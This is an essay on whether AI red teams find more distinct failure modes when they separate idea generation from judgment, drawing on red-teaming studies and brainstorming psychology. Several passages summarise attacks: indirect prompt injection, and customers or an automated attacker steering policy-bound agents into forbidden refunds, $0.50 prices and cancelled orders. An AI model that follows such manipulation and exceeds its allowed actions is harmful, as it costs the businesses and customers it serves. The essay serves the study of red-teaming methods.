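# Separating idea generation from judgment in AI red teaming

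## What is being separated, and what would count as finding more?

AI red teaming means deliberately looking for ways an AI system fails, usually so that its developer can fix them before someone exploits them. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and with the developers. The people or programs that do this work are called the red team.

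People doing creative work are often advised to produce ideas first and judge them afterwards. For a red team, that would mean listing possible failures and attacks before deciding which are worth pursuing. Whether teams that work this way find more kinds of failure depends on what they separate and how they count what they find.

### How a red team works

Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant that can read order records, answer customers' questions and issue refunds. Its instructions contain the shop's refund policy: refunds go back to the original payment method, customers must ask within thirty days, and a supervisor must approve anything above a set sum. A red team of five has two days to find out how a dishonest customer could get a refund that the policy forbids.

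Researchers study systems very like this one. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) examines customer-service agents that must apply rules on refunds and cancellations while users try to get round them for personal gain. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a retailer with a written policy, a database and 33 tools the assistant can use. A simulated customer, who cannot see the policy, tells a plausible story and changes tactics when the assistant resists. In one scenario, the customer wants a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the approval the policy requires.

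The target model is the AI system under test, here the shop's assistant. It includes the assistant's instructions and settings, so if the shop rewrites the refund policy, the team has a new target. A goal is the failure the team tries to cause, such as a refund to a stranger's card. An attack is the input the team uses to cause it, which here could be one message or a whole conversation.

A judge, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, then decides whether the output is a failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define the judge as a function that takes the system's response and the request behind it and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. They distinguish the judge's decision from the criterion it stands in for, such as the verdict a policy expert would give, and the two can disagree.

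In the refund case, a program can do much of the judging because it can check where the money went, but someone still has to choose the rule. Hashemi Rad and colleagues record a failure if the assistant uses a forbidden tool, or if the final database differs from the one that the authorised actions would have produced. Under that rule, an assistant fails if it blocks a fraud but then refuses the same customer's legitimate request. A shop that cared only about lost money would want a narrower rule, which would produce a different list of failures.

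A failure mode is a kind of failure, not a single instance. Suppose the assistant will send a refund to any card number a customer types in. If fifty conversations end that way, they count as fifty failures but only one failure mode.

A tester working by hand plays the customer, types a message, reads the reply and tries something else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models using indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while it works for someone else. They made 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The organisers had written the scenarios in advance and specified a harmful action for each, so participants searched for attacks but did not have to think of goals.

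A program can run the same loop. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The attacking model receives a goal, sends an attack, observes the response and revises. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), includes a case close to the refund example. The target was an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, the attacking model got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

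Many developers combine the two. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated methods produce more attacks than people can, but have tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that do not work. That weakness is one reason to ask whether organising the search differently would help.

### Working apart, holding back criticism, choosing goals first

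"Separating generation from judgment" can refer to three different arrangements, and the refund team could adopt any of them without the others.

The five testers could each write a list of ideas alone, and the team leader could then merge the lists and remove duplicates. Psychologists call this a nominal group. In an interacting group, the five would sit together and hear each other's suggestions as they came. Language models can work either way too. Five sessions can run with no shared text, or each model can read what the others have proposed. Neither arrangement requires a rule about criticism.

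The testers could instead defer judgment. They sit together and hear every idea, but no one may criticize an idea until the list is finished. In red teaming, a team can judge an idea in two ways. A colleague may guess that the assistant would never approve such a refund, or the team may try the attack and get evidence of whether the refund goes through. If only colleagues' objections are banned, the testers can still run attacks as they go and follow whatever works. A two-phase design is stricter, because the team generates all its candidates before it tests or filters any of them.

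The team could instead choose goals first. The testers list the outcomes they want to cause: a refund to someone else's card, a refund long after the deadline, two refunds for one order, the release of another customer's address. They then work out what to send the assistant to cause each one. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, built an automated version. One component generates a varied set of goals, and a second, the attacker, writes an attack for a given goal. They split the task because an attacker that learns from success alone tends to repeat nearly the same successful attack.

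Their system chooses goals first but does not postpone judgment of the attacks. The attacker trains by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, and a judge scores its attacks throughout. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in a system that searches for prompt-injection weaknesses. The system first proposes what to test, as a combination of harmful consequence, method and place of attack, and a separate component writes the text. The results of each round then shape the next round's proposals. If either system does well, that gives some support to choosing goals first, but not to holding back criticism, since neither system does so.

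Other designs change several things at once. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that devises test scenarios in one stage, runs them in a second and scores the transcripts in a third. This resembles a two-phase design, but a researcher chooses the behaviour to look for beforehand, and the program that runs each conversation adapts to the target's replies. A good result could come from any of these features.

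The same difficulty affects an experiment by Wallace and colleagues, who gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to a target. The attacker made its attempts either independently or in sequence, where it could see its earlier attempts and the target's responses. The sequential attacker succeeded more often for the same number of queries, and its advantage grew as that number rose. This result does not clearly count against separation, because the independent attempts lacked both sight of earlier attempts and feedback from the target, and either could explain the difference. The experiment also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of failure they exposed.

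An experiment on one arrangement is therefore not evidence for the others. For example, finding that people produce more ideas in separate rooms does not show that a team in one room should ban criticism, or that an automated system should finalize its goals before it writes attacks.

### Yield, diversity and coverage

"Finding more" is just as ambiguous, since it can refer to yield, diversity or coverage. Yield is the number of successful attacks. Diversity is how much the items in a set differ from one another. Coverage is the share of the target's failure modes that the red team has found. If the target has N failure modes and the team's successes fall into k of them, coverage is k/N, however many successes there are.

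Suppose the refund assistant has 25 failure modes, and two teams each run 1,000 attacks.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks run | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful attacks (yield) | 500 | 40 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 4% |
| Distinct failure modes found | 3 | 20 |
| Coverage | 12% | 80% |

Team A's yield is over twelve times Team B's, probably because it found one or two tricks that work nearly every time and repeated them with small changes. If the shop repairs what Team A found, 22 failure modes remain, compared with five if it repairs what Team B found.

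Gaps of this size do occur in software testing, where fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) traced 57,044 crashing inputs to nine bugs in one program, though a popular fuzzing tool would have counted every input as unique. One bug accounted for 31,103 of those inputs and another for two.

Red-teaming results show the same tension between yield and breadth on a smaller scale. He and colleagues tested reduced versions of their system. A version that only followed up promising leads succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A version that only looked for new leads succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. Part of the difference in vulnerabilities found was built in, because the first version could work only on leads from an initial survey of the target. The full system, with both components, did best on both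 measures, at 52.4% and 96, so a team does not always have to trade yield for breadth.

A diverse set of attacks can still cover only one failure mode. The refund team could write forty conversations in different languages, tones and customer roles that all end the same way, with money on an unverified card. Attacks that are nearly the same can also reach many different goals. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 successful attacks, almost identical in wording, that worked against nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, each with a different goal. However diversity is measured, the measure can't replace a count of failure modes.

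Coverage is also hard to measure because nobody knows N. Researchers can estimate it to a degree, but most use a list that they can see in full. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) takes a catalogue of 34 techniques for writing prompt injections and reports the share that succeeded at least once. In its tests, reworking one strong opening attack brought success in fewer attempts, while trying every entry in the catalogue made far more techniques work. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six broad categories of threat. Both lists are reasonable measures, but a score of 100% on either reveals little about failures that the list leaves out. The catalogue also sorts attacks by how they are written, so it counts two techniques separately even if both lead to the same wrongful refund.

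Attack success rate is also ambiguous. It can mean the share of attacks that succeed, as in the table above, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. If each independent attempt has a 4% chance of success, a team that makes 100 attempts per scenario will succeed in about 98% of scenarios, since 1 − 0.96^100 ≈ 0.98. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a replica of the prompt-injection competition, against 13% for human red teamers. These per-scenario rates can't be compared with the 3% of individual attempts that succeeded in the competition itself. The scenarios also supplied the goals, so the result doesn't show whether people or the model would think of more kinds of failure.

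### The question in testable form

With these terms defined, an experiment could test whether a two-phase design finds more distinct, confirmed failure modes than one that generates and judges ideas at the same time, given the same budget of time or queries.

To count distinct successes, the team needs a rule for deciding when two are the same. In the refund example, it could treat two successes as one failure mode when the assistant breaks the same policy rule through the same action. Fuzzing researchers have tried to automate this step, and *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) groups crashes by the type of error and where in the code it arose. Such rules can split one bug into many or merge different bugs. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, a similar method counted the nine bugs as 595, and about 16% of its labels covered more than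 one bug. A conversation with an assistant leaves no comparable trace in code, so a red team has to rely more on people to sort the failures, and those people should not know which team found them.

"Confirmed" means that the failure is real and happens again. Language models respond with some randomness, so a refund that went through once may not go through a second time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many did not work again. Without this check, a team could lengthen its list with flukes and the judge's mistakes.

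The choice of budget, such as hours or queries, can bias the comparison. A two-phase team that spends its first day writing ideas sends no queries that day, while a team that tests from the start can send hundreds. Equal hours may therefore favour the team that tests from the start, and equal queries may favour the team that had longer to think. For automated systems, the number of attempts is also a poor measure, because some systems use much more computation per attempt than others. Damianakis and Psounis report that one attempt, with training included, takes 0.6 seconds of processor time for their own system and between 2.9 and 14.5 seconds for three others, so they gave each system equal compute in their main comparison.

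One run of each design would not be enough either. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, every run found the same three bugs, and no run found more than five of the other six. Comparing one two-phase team with one ordinary team could show a gap of several failure modes even if the two methods were equally good.

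## Do people produce more distinct ideas when they work apart?

Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, coined the word "brainstorming" in the 1950s and meant it for groups. Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020), in *Group creativity*, list his four rules: aim for as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on and combine others' ideas, and do not criticise. Osborn claimed that the average person who follows these rules in a group can think up twice as many ideas as when working alone.

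In 1958 the psychologists Taylor, Berry and Block published the first test of this claim. They gave the rules and the same three problems to twelve groups of four men and to 48 men who worked alone. They then randomly sorted the men who had worked alone into twelve "nominal groups" of four and pooled each group's ideas. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that had worked together. Osborn had claimed a difference of about that size in favor of working together.

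Most later experiments had the same result. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared the two kinds of group, including the one from 1958. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, all with pairs, showed no difference, although in a fifth experiment with pairs, those working together did produce fewer ideas. The result is not limited to student volunteers. *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples* (Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad, 1963) tested 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company. Each person tackled some problems alone and others in a group of four, and the nominal groups again produced more ideas.

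### How researchers score a nominal group

Suppose four testers from the refund team spend 15 minutes in separate rooms, listing ways a customer might cheat the assistant. They write 12, 9, 15 and 10 ideas, 46 in total. The team leader combines the lists and removes 14 repeats, so the nominal group scores 32. Four other testers work together around a table for 15 minutes and produce 28 different ideas, so they score 28.

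The testers at the table listed 28 ideas together, far more than the best individual's 15 but fewer than the 32 that four people might have listed separately. Rietzschel and Nijstad report that people in North America, Western Europe and Japan believe that groups brainstorm better than individuals. The comparison may help explain why the finding surprises people, since someone who leaves a meeting with 28 ideas has no reason to think of the 32 that the group might have produced by working apart.

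Both arrangements take 15 minutes and use an hour of combined working time. Some researchers have suggested giving the group a full hour, so that each member has as much time to speak as a person working alone. Diehl and Stroebe thought this could favour the group unfairly, because its members can keep thinking while someone else talks.

The score also depends on someone deciding which ideas are the same. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, an assistant copied each idea onto a card, and another assistant removed the repeats without knowing whether the cards came from a real or a nominal group. When a second person repeated the sorting on a sample, the two agreed on 99.64% of all possible pairs of ideas. High agreement is easy to reach on this measure because most pairs of ideas are obviously different. A list of 80 ideas contains 3,160 pairs, so the two would disagree on about 11 of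 them at the same rate. That could change a score by several ideas, but it could not produce the gaps of 40 or 50 ideas that these experiments found.

### Free riding and the fear of being judged

Psychologists have offered three main explanations for the loss. Group members may free ride, doing less because others will do the work and nobody will notice. They may feel evaluation apprehension and keep ideas back for fear of what others will think. Or the cause may be production blocking, where members have to wait because only one person can speak at a time. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out how much each explanation matters.

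Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment tested free riding. They paid 48 male pupils, aged 15 to 17, to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". The pupils worked for 15 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. Half expected the researchers to assess each person's output, and half expected them to assess only the pooled output of four people. If free riding caused the loss, the loss should have largely disappeared among pupils who expected personal assessment.

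With personal assessment, nominal groups, whose members worked apart, averaged 84.3 ideas and real groups averaged 32.3. With collective assessment, the averages were 64.7 and 23.7. Personal assessment therefore raised output by roughly a third, while working apart multiplied it by more than two and a half. Whether people worked alone or together accounted for 83% of the variation in scores, and the type of assessment accounted for 8%.

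The second experiment looked at evaluation apprehension in 36 male psychology students working alone. Diehl and Stroebe told some of them that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate their ideas, told others that psychology classes would watch a video of their session, and told the rest nothing about evaluation. Each student worked on two topics for 15 minutes apiece. Averaged over the topics, students who expected no evaluation produced about 46 ideas each, compared with about 26 for those who expected either audience.

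Some topics were controversial because students had to argue for something they and their classmates opposed, such as reducing the number of guest workers. Others were harmless, such as improving television entertainment. Diehl and Stroebe had predicted that the threat of evaluation would reduce output only on controversial topics, but it reduced output on both kinds.

Being judged can clearly reduce the number of ideas a person offers, but this does not show that judgment explains the difference between groups and individuals. If members of a group already feel judged by each other, adding outside judges should reduce their number of ideas only slightly, and much less than it does for people working alone. The third experiment tested this prediction with 64 psychology students, half of them women, who worked on the guest-worker topic. It combined the instructions about assessment from the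 first experiment with the mirror and camera from the second.

| Average number of distinct ideas per four people | Real group | Nominal group |
|---|---|---|
| Collective assessment, no judges or camera | 34.5 | 82 |
| Collective assessment, judges and camera | 36 | 78 |
| Personal assessment, no judges or camera | 52.5 | 102 |
| Personal assessment, judges and camera | 40 | 66 |

The judges and camera reduced output only when people expected to be assessed personally. In that case, nominal groups produced 36 fewer ideas on average and real groups 12.5 fewer. Nominal groups lost more, as predicted, but the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant. With 64 people divided among eight conditions, each average comes from only two groups of four, and Diehl and Stroebe acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to show the effect. Evaluation apprehension could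 therefore still be a partial cause. It is unlikely to be the main one, since even the lowest average for nominal groups, 66, was higher than the highest for real groups, 52.5.

Everyone in these experiments, whether working alone or in a group, was told not to criticize ideas, so the results do not show whether that rule helps.

### Waiting for a turn

Nobody can remove turn-taking from an ordinary conversation, so for their fourth experiment Diehl and Stroebe imposed it on people working alone. They asked 60 psychology students for ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat together in groups of four and some worked alone in the usual way. The rest sat in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of four lights, one for each person in their set of four. When someone spoke, that person's light came on in every room, and it went off after 1.5 seconds of silence.

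The researchers varied the rules for the lights. In two conditions, students could speak only when all the lights were off, as if they were waiting for a pause in a conversation. They heard one another through earphones in one of these conditions and heard nothing in the second. In another condition, the lights still worked, but the students knew they could ignore them.

| Arrangement | Had to wait to speak? | Heard the others? | Average number of distinct ideas per four people |
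|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one room | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, no earphones | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | No | No | 102.7 |
| Working alone in the usual way | No | No | 106.0 |

Students who had to wait produced fewer than half as many ideas as those who did not. The three conditions with waiting did not differ significantly from one another, nor did the two without it. Each average comes from only three sets of four people, but the gap is large enough to be clear despite the small sample.

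This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the students who obeyed the lights without earphones worked in nearly the same conditions as people working alone. They each had a separate room, expected to be assessed personally, and had no colleagues listening, yet they produced less than half as much as students who could speak freely.

A larger experiment reached a similar result using a different method. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking on the Performance of Brainstorming* (1992), a master's thesis, tested 171 psychology students in groups of three. Groups with little production blocking came up with significantly more ideas than groups with a lot of it. Evaluation from outside the group had no significant adverse effect.

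### Why waiting costs ideas

The evidence does not fit the obvious explanation, a shortage of speaking time. In the fourth experiment, groups that sat together talked for only 73% of the time available. Group members also tended to run out of ideas before a session ended.

Diehl and Stroebe considered several other ways waiting might do harm. People may forget an idea before they can say it, drop it because it no longer seems relevant or original after they hear other suggestions, or be distracted from thinking by listening. The second and third explanations require people to hear one another, yet students without earphones did about as badly as students with them. Forgetting could still play a part, and so could the limits of short-term memory. It holds only a few ideas, so someone trying to remember one has less room to develop the next.

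They also suggested that waiting affects motivation. A person alone in a room with a microphone may feel obliged to fill the silence, while a member of a group can let others talk. None of the four experiments tested this directly.

Later work focused on memory. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003) had people work individually at computer terminals with simulated delays, controlling how long each delay lasted and whether it was predictable. Fairly long delays disrupted how people organised their ideas. Unpredictable delays made their thinking less flexible, which in psychology generally means that they moved less readily between categories of idea. For a red team, this loss of flexibility may matter more than having fewer ideas overall, since a less flexible tester may miss whole kinds of failure.

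*How the group affects the mind* (Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) gives a fuller account, which treats idea generation as a repeated search of memory in two stages. A person first activates knowledge relevant to the problem, then uses it to produce ideas. A refund tester might start by thinking about gift cards, then think of a refund to a gift card that the customer has already spent or that belongs to someone else. When the tester can't think of any more ideas about gift cards, they search memory again and perhaps start on delivery dates. People tend to stop after enough searches that produce nothing.

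According to the model, turn-taking interferes with both stages. If the tester has to wait two minutes before mentioning the spent gift card, the thoughts that would have led to the next idea may have faded. But under the same model, other people can also help, because a colleague's remark about delivery dates can activate knowledge that the tester would not have reached alone. In ordinary meetings, the harm from taking turns has usually outweighed any benefit from hearing other people's ideas.

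Diehl and Stroebe therefore proposed that people first develop ideas individually and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. This combines working apart with postponing judgment. Their experiments support working individually first, but they did not test the whole procedure.

### When the loss is larger

Meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically, gave a different view of the causes. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, confirmed that real groups generally do worse than nominal groups, in both the quantity and the quality of their ideas. They found a larger loss in four circumstances:

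- when the groups were larger;
- when an experimenter was present;
- when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down;
- when the members of the nominal group were truly alone, instead of working separately in the same room.

Mullen and colleagues concluded that social explanations fit this pattern best. They thought it only marginally supported procedural explanations, such as blocking, and contradicted economic ones, such as free riding.

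The effect of an experimenter's presence suggests that being watched matters, which agrees with Diehl and Stroebe's second experiment. The other circumstances are harder to interpret. People in larger groups wait longer to speak, but they also face a bigger audience and can more easily leave the work to others. Writing can remove the wait, but it also spares people from speaking in front of others. Studies that differ in one of these respects often differ in several more. Diehl and Stroebe's fourth experiment imposed turn-taking on some people and not on others, so it should be better evidence about the effect of turn-taking than comparisons between such studies.

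Whatever the cause, group size matters when planning a red-team session. Two people may lose few or no ideas by meeting, but a group of twelve is likely to miss many that its members could have thought of working apart.

### Sharing ideas without taking turns

If waiting to speak causes most of the loss, a group should be able to avoid it and still exchange ideas. In brainwriting, people all write their ideas on paper at the same time and pass the notes around. In electronic brainstorming, they type at the same time and read each other's ideas on a screen. Rietzschel and Nijstad report that the loss disappeared when groups used such methods. They add that reading other people's ideas can lead people to ideas they probably would not have had otherwise.

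How much a group gains depends on its size and on what it is compared with. *Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size* reports two experiments that compared typing ideas with saying them aloud. One used 120 students in groups of two, four and six, and the other used 144 students in groups of six and twelve. Larger groups produced more unique ideas, and more high-quality ones, when they typed than when they talked. In smaller groups, the two methods differed less.

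However, people working apart also do better than a spoken meeting, so outperforming one is a weak test. A review by Stroebe and Diehl concluded that even the most successful remedies had only raised group members to the level they would have reached individually. But in three experiments reported in *Idea Generation in Computer-Based Groups* (1994), large groups that shared ideas by computer produced more than nominal groups of the same size. Based on a fourth experiment, the paper attributed a significant part of this advantage to the absence of blocking.

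That explanation seems incomplete, because people who work alone do not have to wait either. Removing the wait can help a group match them, but something else must explain why the group does better. Its members may prompt each other to think of new things, or they may avoid repeating ideas because they can see what is already on the list.

Repetition matters more as groups grow. Suppose there are 100 possible ideas about a problem, and each person working alone has a 20% chance of thinking of any one of them. The expected number of distinct ideas from n people is then 100 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ). Four people would write about 80 ideas, of which 59 would be distinct. Twelve people would write about 240, of which only 93 would be distinct, so more than half would be repeats. A group of twelve therefore has much more to gain from seeing the shared list than a group of four.

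Researchers have disagreed about whether large groups gain from brainstorming electronically. Dennis and Valacich argued in 1999, in *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, that any benefit for small groups is an illusion and that such groups might do better working apart. They saw clear benefits over nominal groups for large groups, which they defined as nine or more people. A reply in the same journal, *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity*, argued that neither the theory nor the data were sufficient to establish these benefits. Dennis and Williams (2008), in *Group Size Effects in Electronic Brainstorming*, point out that working electronically also has drawbacks, since typing can be slower than speaking and other people's ideas can interfere with one's own.

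The dispute makes little difference for the five refund testers, because neither side claims that a group that small would list more ideas by sharing a screen than by working separately. A company that invites thirty people to look for failures has more reason to try a shared list, ideally alongside a comparison group working apart.

*Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* recommends alternating between solitary and group work, exchanging ideas in writing or by computer, and mixing people with different backgrounds. This advice is based partly on computer simulations of memory, in which groups could reach ideas that individuals were less likely to find.

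### Number and quality

Nearly all of these results are counts of ideas, and a longer list is not always better. Whether nominal groups also do better on quality depends on how quality is measured. Six of the experiments in Diehl and Stroebe's table added up the quality ratings of all the ideas, and nominal groups scored higher in every one. But this total rises with the number of ideas, even if the extra ones are mediocre. Experiments that used the average rating, the number of good ideas or the number of original ideas showed no consistent pattern.

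In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, nominal groups produced more good ideas than real groups, although the average quality of their ideas was the same. Assistants rated every idea for originality and feasibility on five-point scales. Diehl and Stroebe counted an idea as good if it had the top rating on one scale and at least the second-best on the other. With personal assessment, nominal groups had 13.3 good ideas and real groups had 3. With collective assessment, the figures were 5.7 and 2. Because the number of good ideas correlated strongly with the total number (0.82), the researchers did not rate quality in their other three experiments.

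*Does quantity generate quality?* (2005) reports a similar correlation, 0.89, in 69 groups of three to eight people. Rietzschel and Nijstad draw the same distinction from the wider literature: people who produce more ideas produce more good ones and more bad ones, while average quality stays about the same. The extra bad ideas do little harm if a red team can easily test everything on its list, but a team that can test only a few has to choose among them, and people are not always good at choosing.

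Several distinct ideas can also describe the same failure mode. The assistants in these experiments removed an idea only if someone had already suggested it, so a nominal group could list twice as many ideas as a real group without finding more failure modes.

*Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), a review of three decades of this research, reports that people had more original ideas when they explored a category in depth, so the widest search doesn't necessarily produce the most original ideas. A tester who spends the whole session on gift cards may come up with the cleverest attack on the list but never think about delivery dates.

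## Does holding back criticism help, and do people then choose well?

To find out whether Osborn's rule against criticism helps, researchers have to give it to some groups and leave it out for others.

### Why Osborn banned criticism

As Rietzschel (2005) explains in *From Quantity to Quality*, a dissertation on how people generate and choose ideas, Osborn believed that people normally censor themselves and voice only some of the ideas they could produce. Removing that habit should lengthen the list, and a longer list should contain more good ideas. If one idea in fifty is excellent, a list of twenty has about a 33% chance of including an excellent one, and a list of a hundred about 87%.

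According to ATD's *Brainstorming Updated*, Osborn also argued that an idea's own worth matters less than the thoughts it may trigger in other people, and that people who judge ideas as they go stop the flow of new ones. He still wanted criticism, but in the version of his rules quoted in Hamilton College's *The Man Who Taught Brains to Storm*, the group withholds it until the next day.

Early evidence supports parts of this argument. Rietzschel cites several researchers who found that people produce more ideas when told to produce as many as possible, including Meadow, Parnes and Reese, who published one of the first tests in 1959. But this finding is about aiming for quantity and doesn't show what a ban on criticism adds.

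Other studies are more directly about judgment. Bartis, Szymanski and Harkins found in 1988 that deferring judgment raised the average quality of people's ideas. In 1964, Dentler and Mackler found that people were better at thinking up unusual uses for a familiar object when they felt safe and relaxed than when the setting was competitive. Diehl and Stroebe also found that students produced fewer ideas when they expected their ideas to be judged.

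These findings suggest that fear of judgment leads to fewer ideas, but a rule against criticism may not remove the fear. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004), Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues point out that people who hear no criticism may still suspect their colleagues of silently criticising them. They cite a 1995 study by Camacho and Paulus, in which socially anxious groups did worse at brainstorming than less anxious groups, but anxiety made no such difference when people worked alone.

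### How early evaluation could narrow a search

Premature evaluation means judging ideas while people are still looking for more. It could make a red team's search narrower as well as shorter.

A group that drops an idea early may also lose the later ideas it might have prompted. Suppose one of the refund testers suggests asking for a refund on an order that never existed. A colleague replies that the assistant looks up every order number, and the group moves on. The suggestion was probably a poor one, but keeping it on the list might have reminded someone of cancelled orders, which do have numbers, or of orders that another customer placed. In Nijstad and Stroebe's account of memory, one person's idea can activate knowledge that another person would not have reached alone.

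People may also tailor their suggestions to the group's standards. If the testers have praised two gift-card ideas as realistic and dismissed three other ideas as far-fetched, everyone knows that a third gift-card idea is the safest to suggest. The list then fills with ideas similar to those approved in the first few minutes, although nobody decided to restrict it.

Criticism can also widen the range of ideas people consider. A criticism such as "It looks up every order number" provides useful information about the target, and might lead someone to ask what happens if the number is real but belongs to someone else. Nemeth and colleagues cite research on dissent suggesting that people who hear a persistent minority view consider a problem from more sides and find solutions they would otherwise miss. They also argue that banning criticism makes people monitor what they say to avoid breaking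 the ban.

### What happens when groups are told to criticise

To test the rule, Nemeth and colleagues asked groups of five students for ways to reduce traffic congestion in the San Francisco Bay Area or in Paris. Four members of each group had 20 minutes to produce ideas, and the fifth wrote them down. Some groups received only the task. The others also heard that the best way to find good solutions is to come up with many, and that they should say anything that came to mind. The researchers then told half of these groups not to criticise anyone's ideas, and the other half that they "SHOULD debate and even criticize each other's ideas".

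| Average number of ideas per group | Task only | Told not to criticise | Told to debate and criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (52 groups) | 19.8 | 23.7 | 24.8 |
| France (39 groups) | 15.5 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Both countries | 17.9 | 21.2 | 23.1 |

In both countries, groups told to criticise produced significantly more ideas than groups given only the task. But the groups told to criticise were also advised to aim for many ideas and speak freely, so this difference is weak evidence about the effect of criticism. The fair comparison is between the two kinds of group that received this advice, and they differed by about two ideas, which was not statistically significant.

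The researchers did find a significant difference on a combined score, which added a quarter of the group's ideas to those each member wrote down alone afterwards. Members told to criticise averaged 7.4, and members told not to averaged 6.9. However, this analysis treated every member as a separate observation, even though the four members of a group shared part of their score. That makes a chance difference more likely to look significant. The safest reading is that encouraging criticism did no measurable harm. This is still a problem for Osborn's theory, because if criticism shuts off ideas, groups told to criticise should have done clearly worse.

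Nemeth and colleagues also don't report how much the groups criticised, so the instruction may have produced real arguments or only a more relaxed conversation. They suggest that permission to criticise might make a remark feel less personal and so reduce the fear of being judged, or that competing views might stimulate new ideas. They favour the second explanation, but their data can't distinguish between the two.

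After the discussion, the American students wrote down any ideas they had thought of but not expressed. Those told to criticise listed more of these than those given only the task, which fits poorly with the idea that permission to criticise freed people to speak. They may have had more ideas and too little time to say them all.

A follow-up gave less encouraging results for criticism. Feinberg and Nemeth (2008), in *The "Rules" of Brainstorming*, gave groups of three students the same traffic problem, again for 20 minutes. They told some groups to criticise and others not to, and presented the advice either as rules or as suggestions. Groups told to criticise averaged 41.1 ideas and groups told not to averaged 45.8, which was not a significant difference either. Both scored almost the same for creativity. Calling the advice "rules" seemed to matter more. On a five-point scale, each group's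 three best ideas averaged 3.76 when the advice came as suggestions and 3.60 when it came as rules, a small but significant difference.

The effect of criticism may depend on the setting. Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta (*Cooperative Criticism*, 2021) ran a field experiment during the planning of a large building project next to MIT. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism*, it covered 100 group sessions with people who had a stake in the project. The researchers told about half of the groups to avoid criticism and the rest to feel free to criticise.

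Walsh, in *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?*, reports that encouraging criticism helped cooperative groups but hurt competitive ones. In groups that the researchers had set up as cooperative, it led to 16% more ideas, which outside raters judged 17% more creative. In groups set up as competitive, it led to 16% fewer ideas, which raters judged 23% less creative.

The researchers told cooperative groups that their only job was to produce ideas. To create competition, they told other groups that they must also highlight one idea as the most promising. The harm could therefore have come from rivalry, or from criticising ideas while knowing that the group must soon choose between them. The same researchers' laboratory experiment, a simulated labour negotiation, supports rivalry as the explanation. Everyone received the same criticism, which helped creativity when two union members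 worked together and hurt it when a union member worked with a manager.

The refund testers all work for the same shop and want the same result, so they resemble the cooperative groups. These experiments give them little reason to ban criticism to get a longer list. It is harder to say whether criticism would make the list less varied, because the experiments measured the number of ideas and their creativity, but not how many kinds of ideas there were.

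### Do people pick their best ideas?

A team that postpones judgment still has to choose among its ideas. In *Productivity is not enough*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) tested whether nominal groups, which produce more ideas, also choose better ones. Rietzschel gives the details in his dissertation.

Students at the University of Amsterdam, in groups of three, suggested ways to improve teaching in their psychology department and then ranked their four best ideas. Interactive groups generated and chose ideas together. In nominal groups, each member worked alone and chose only from their own list. A trained rater scored every idea from one to five for originality and for feasibility. The researchers counted an idea as high-quality if it scored above average on both.

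| Average per group of three | Nominal group | Interactive group |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas generated | 57 | 27 |
| High-quality ideas generated | 13.1 | 4.2 |
| Originality of all ideas | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Originality of the three favourites | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Feasibility of all ideas | 3.69 | 3.94 |
| Feasibility of the three favourites | 3.85 | 3.77 |

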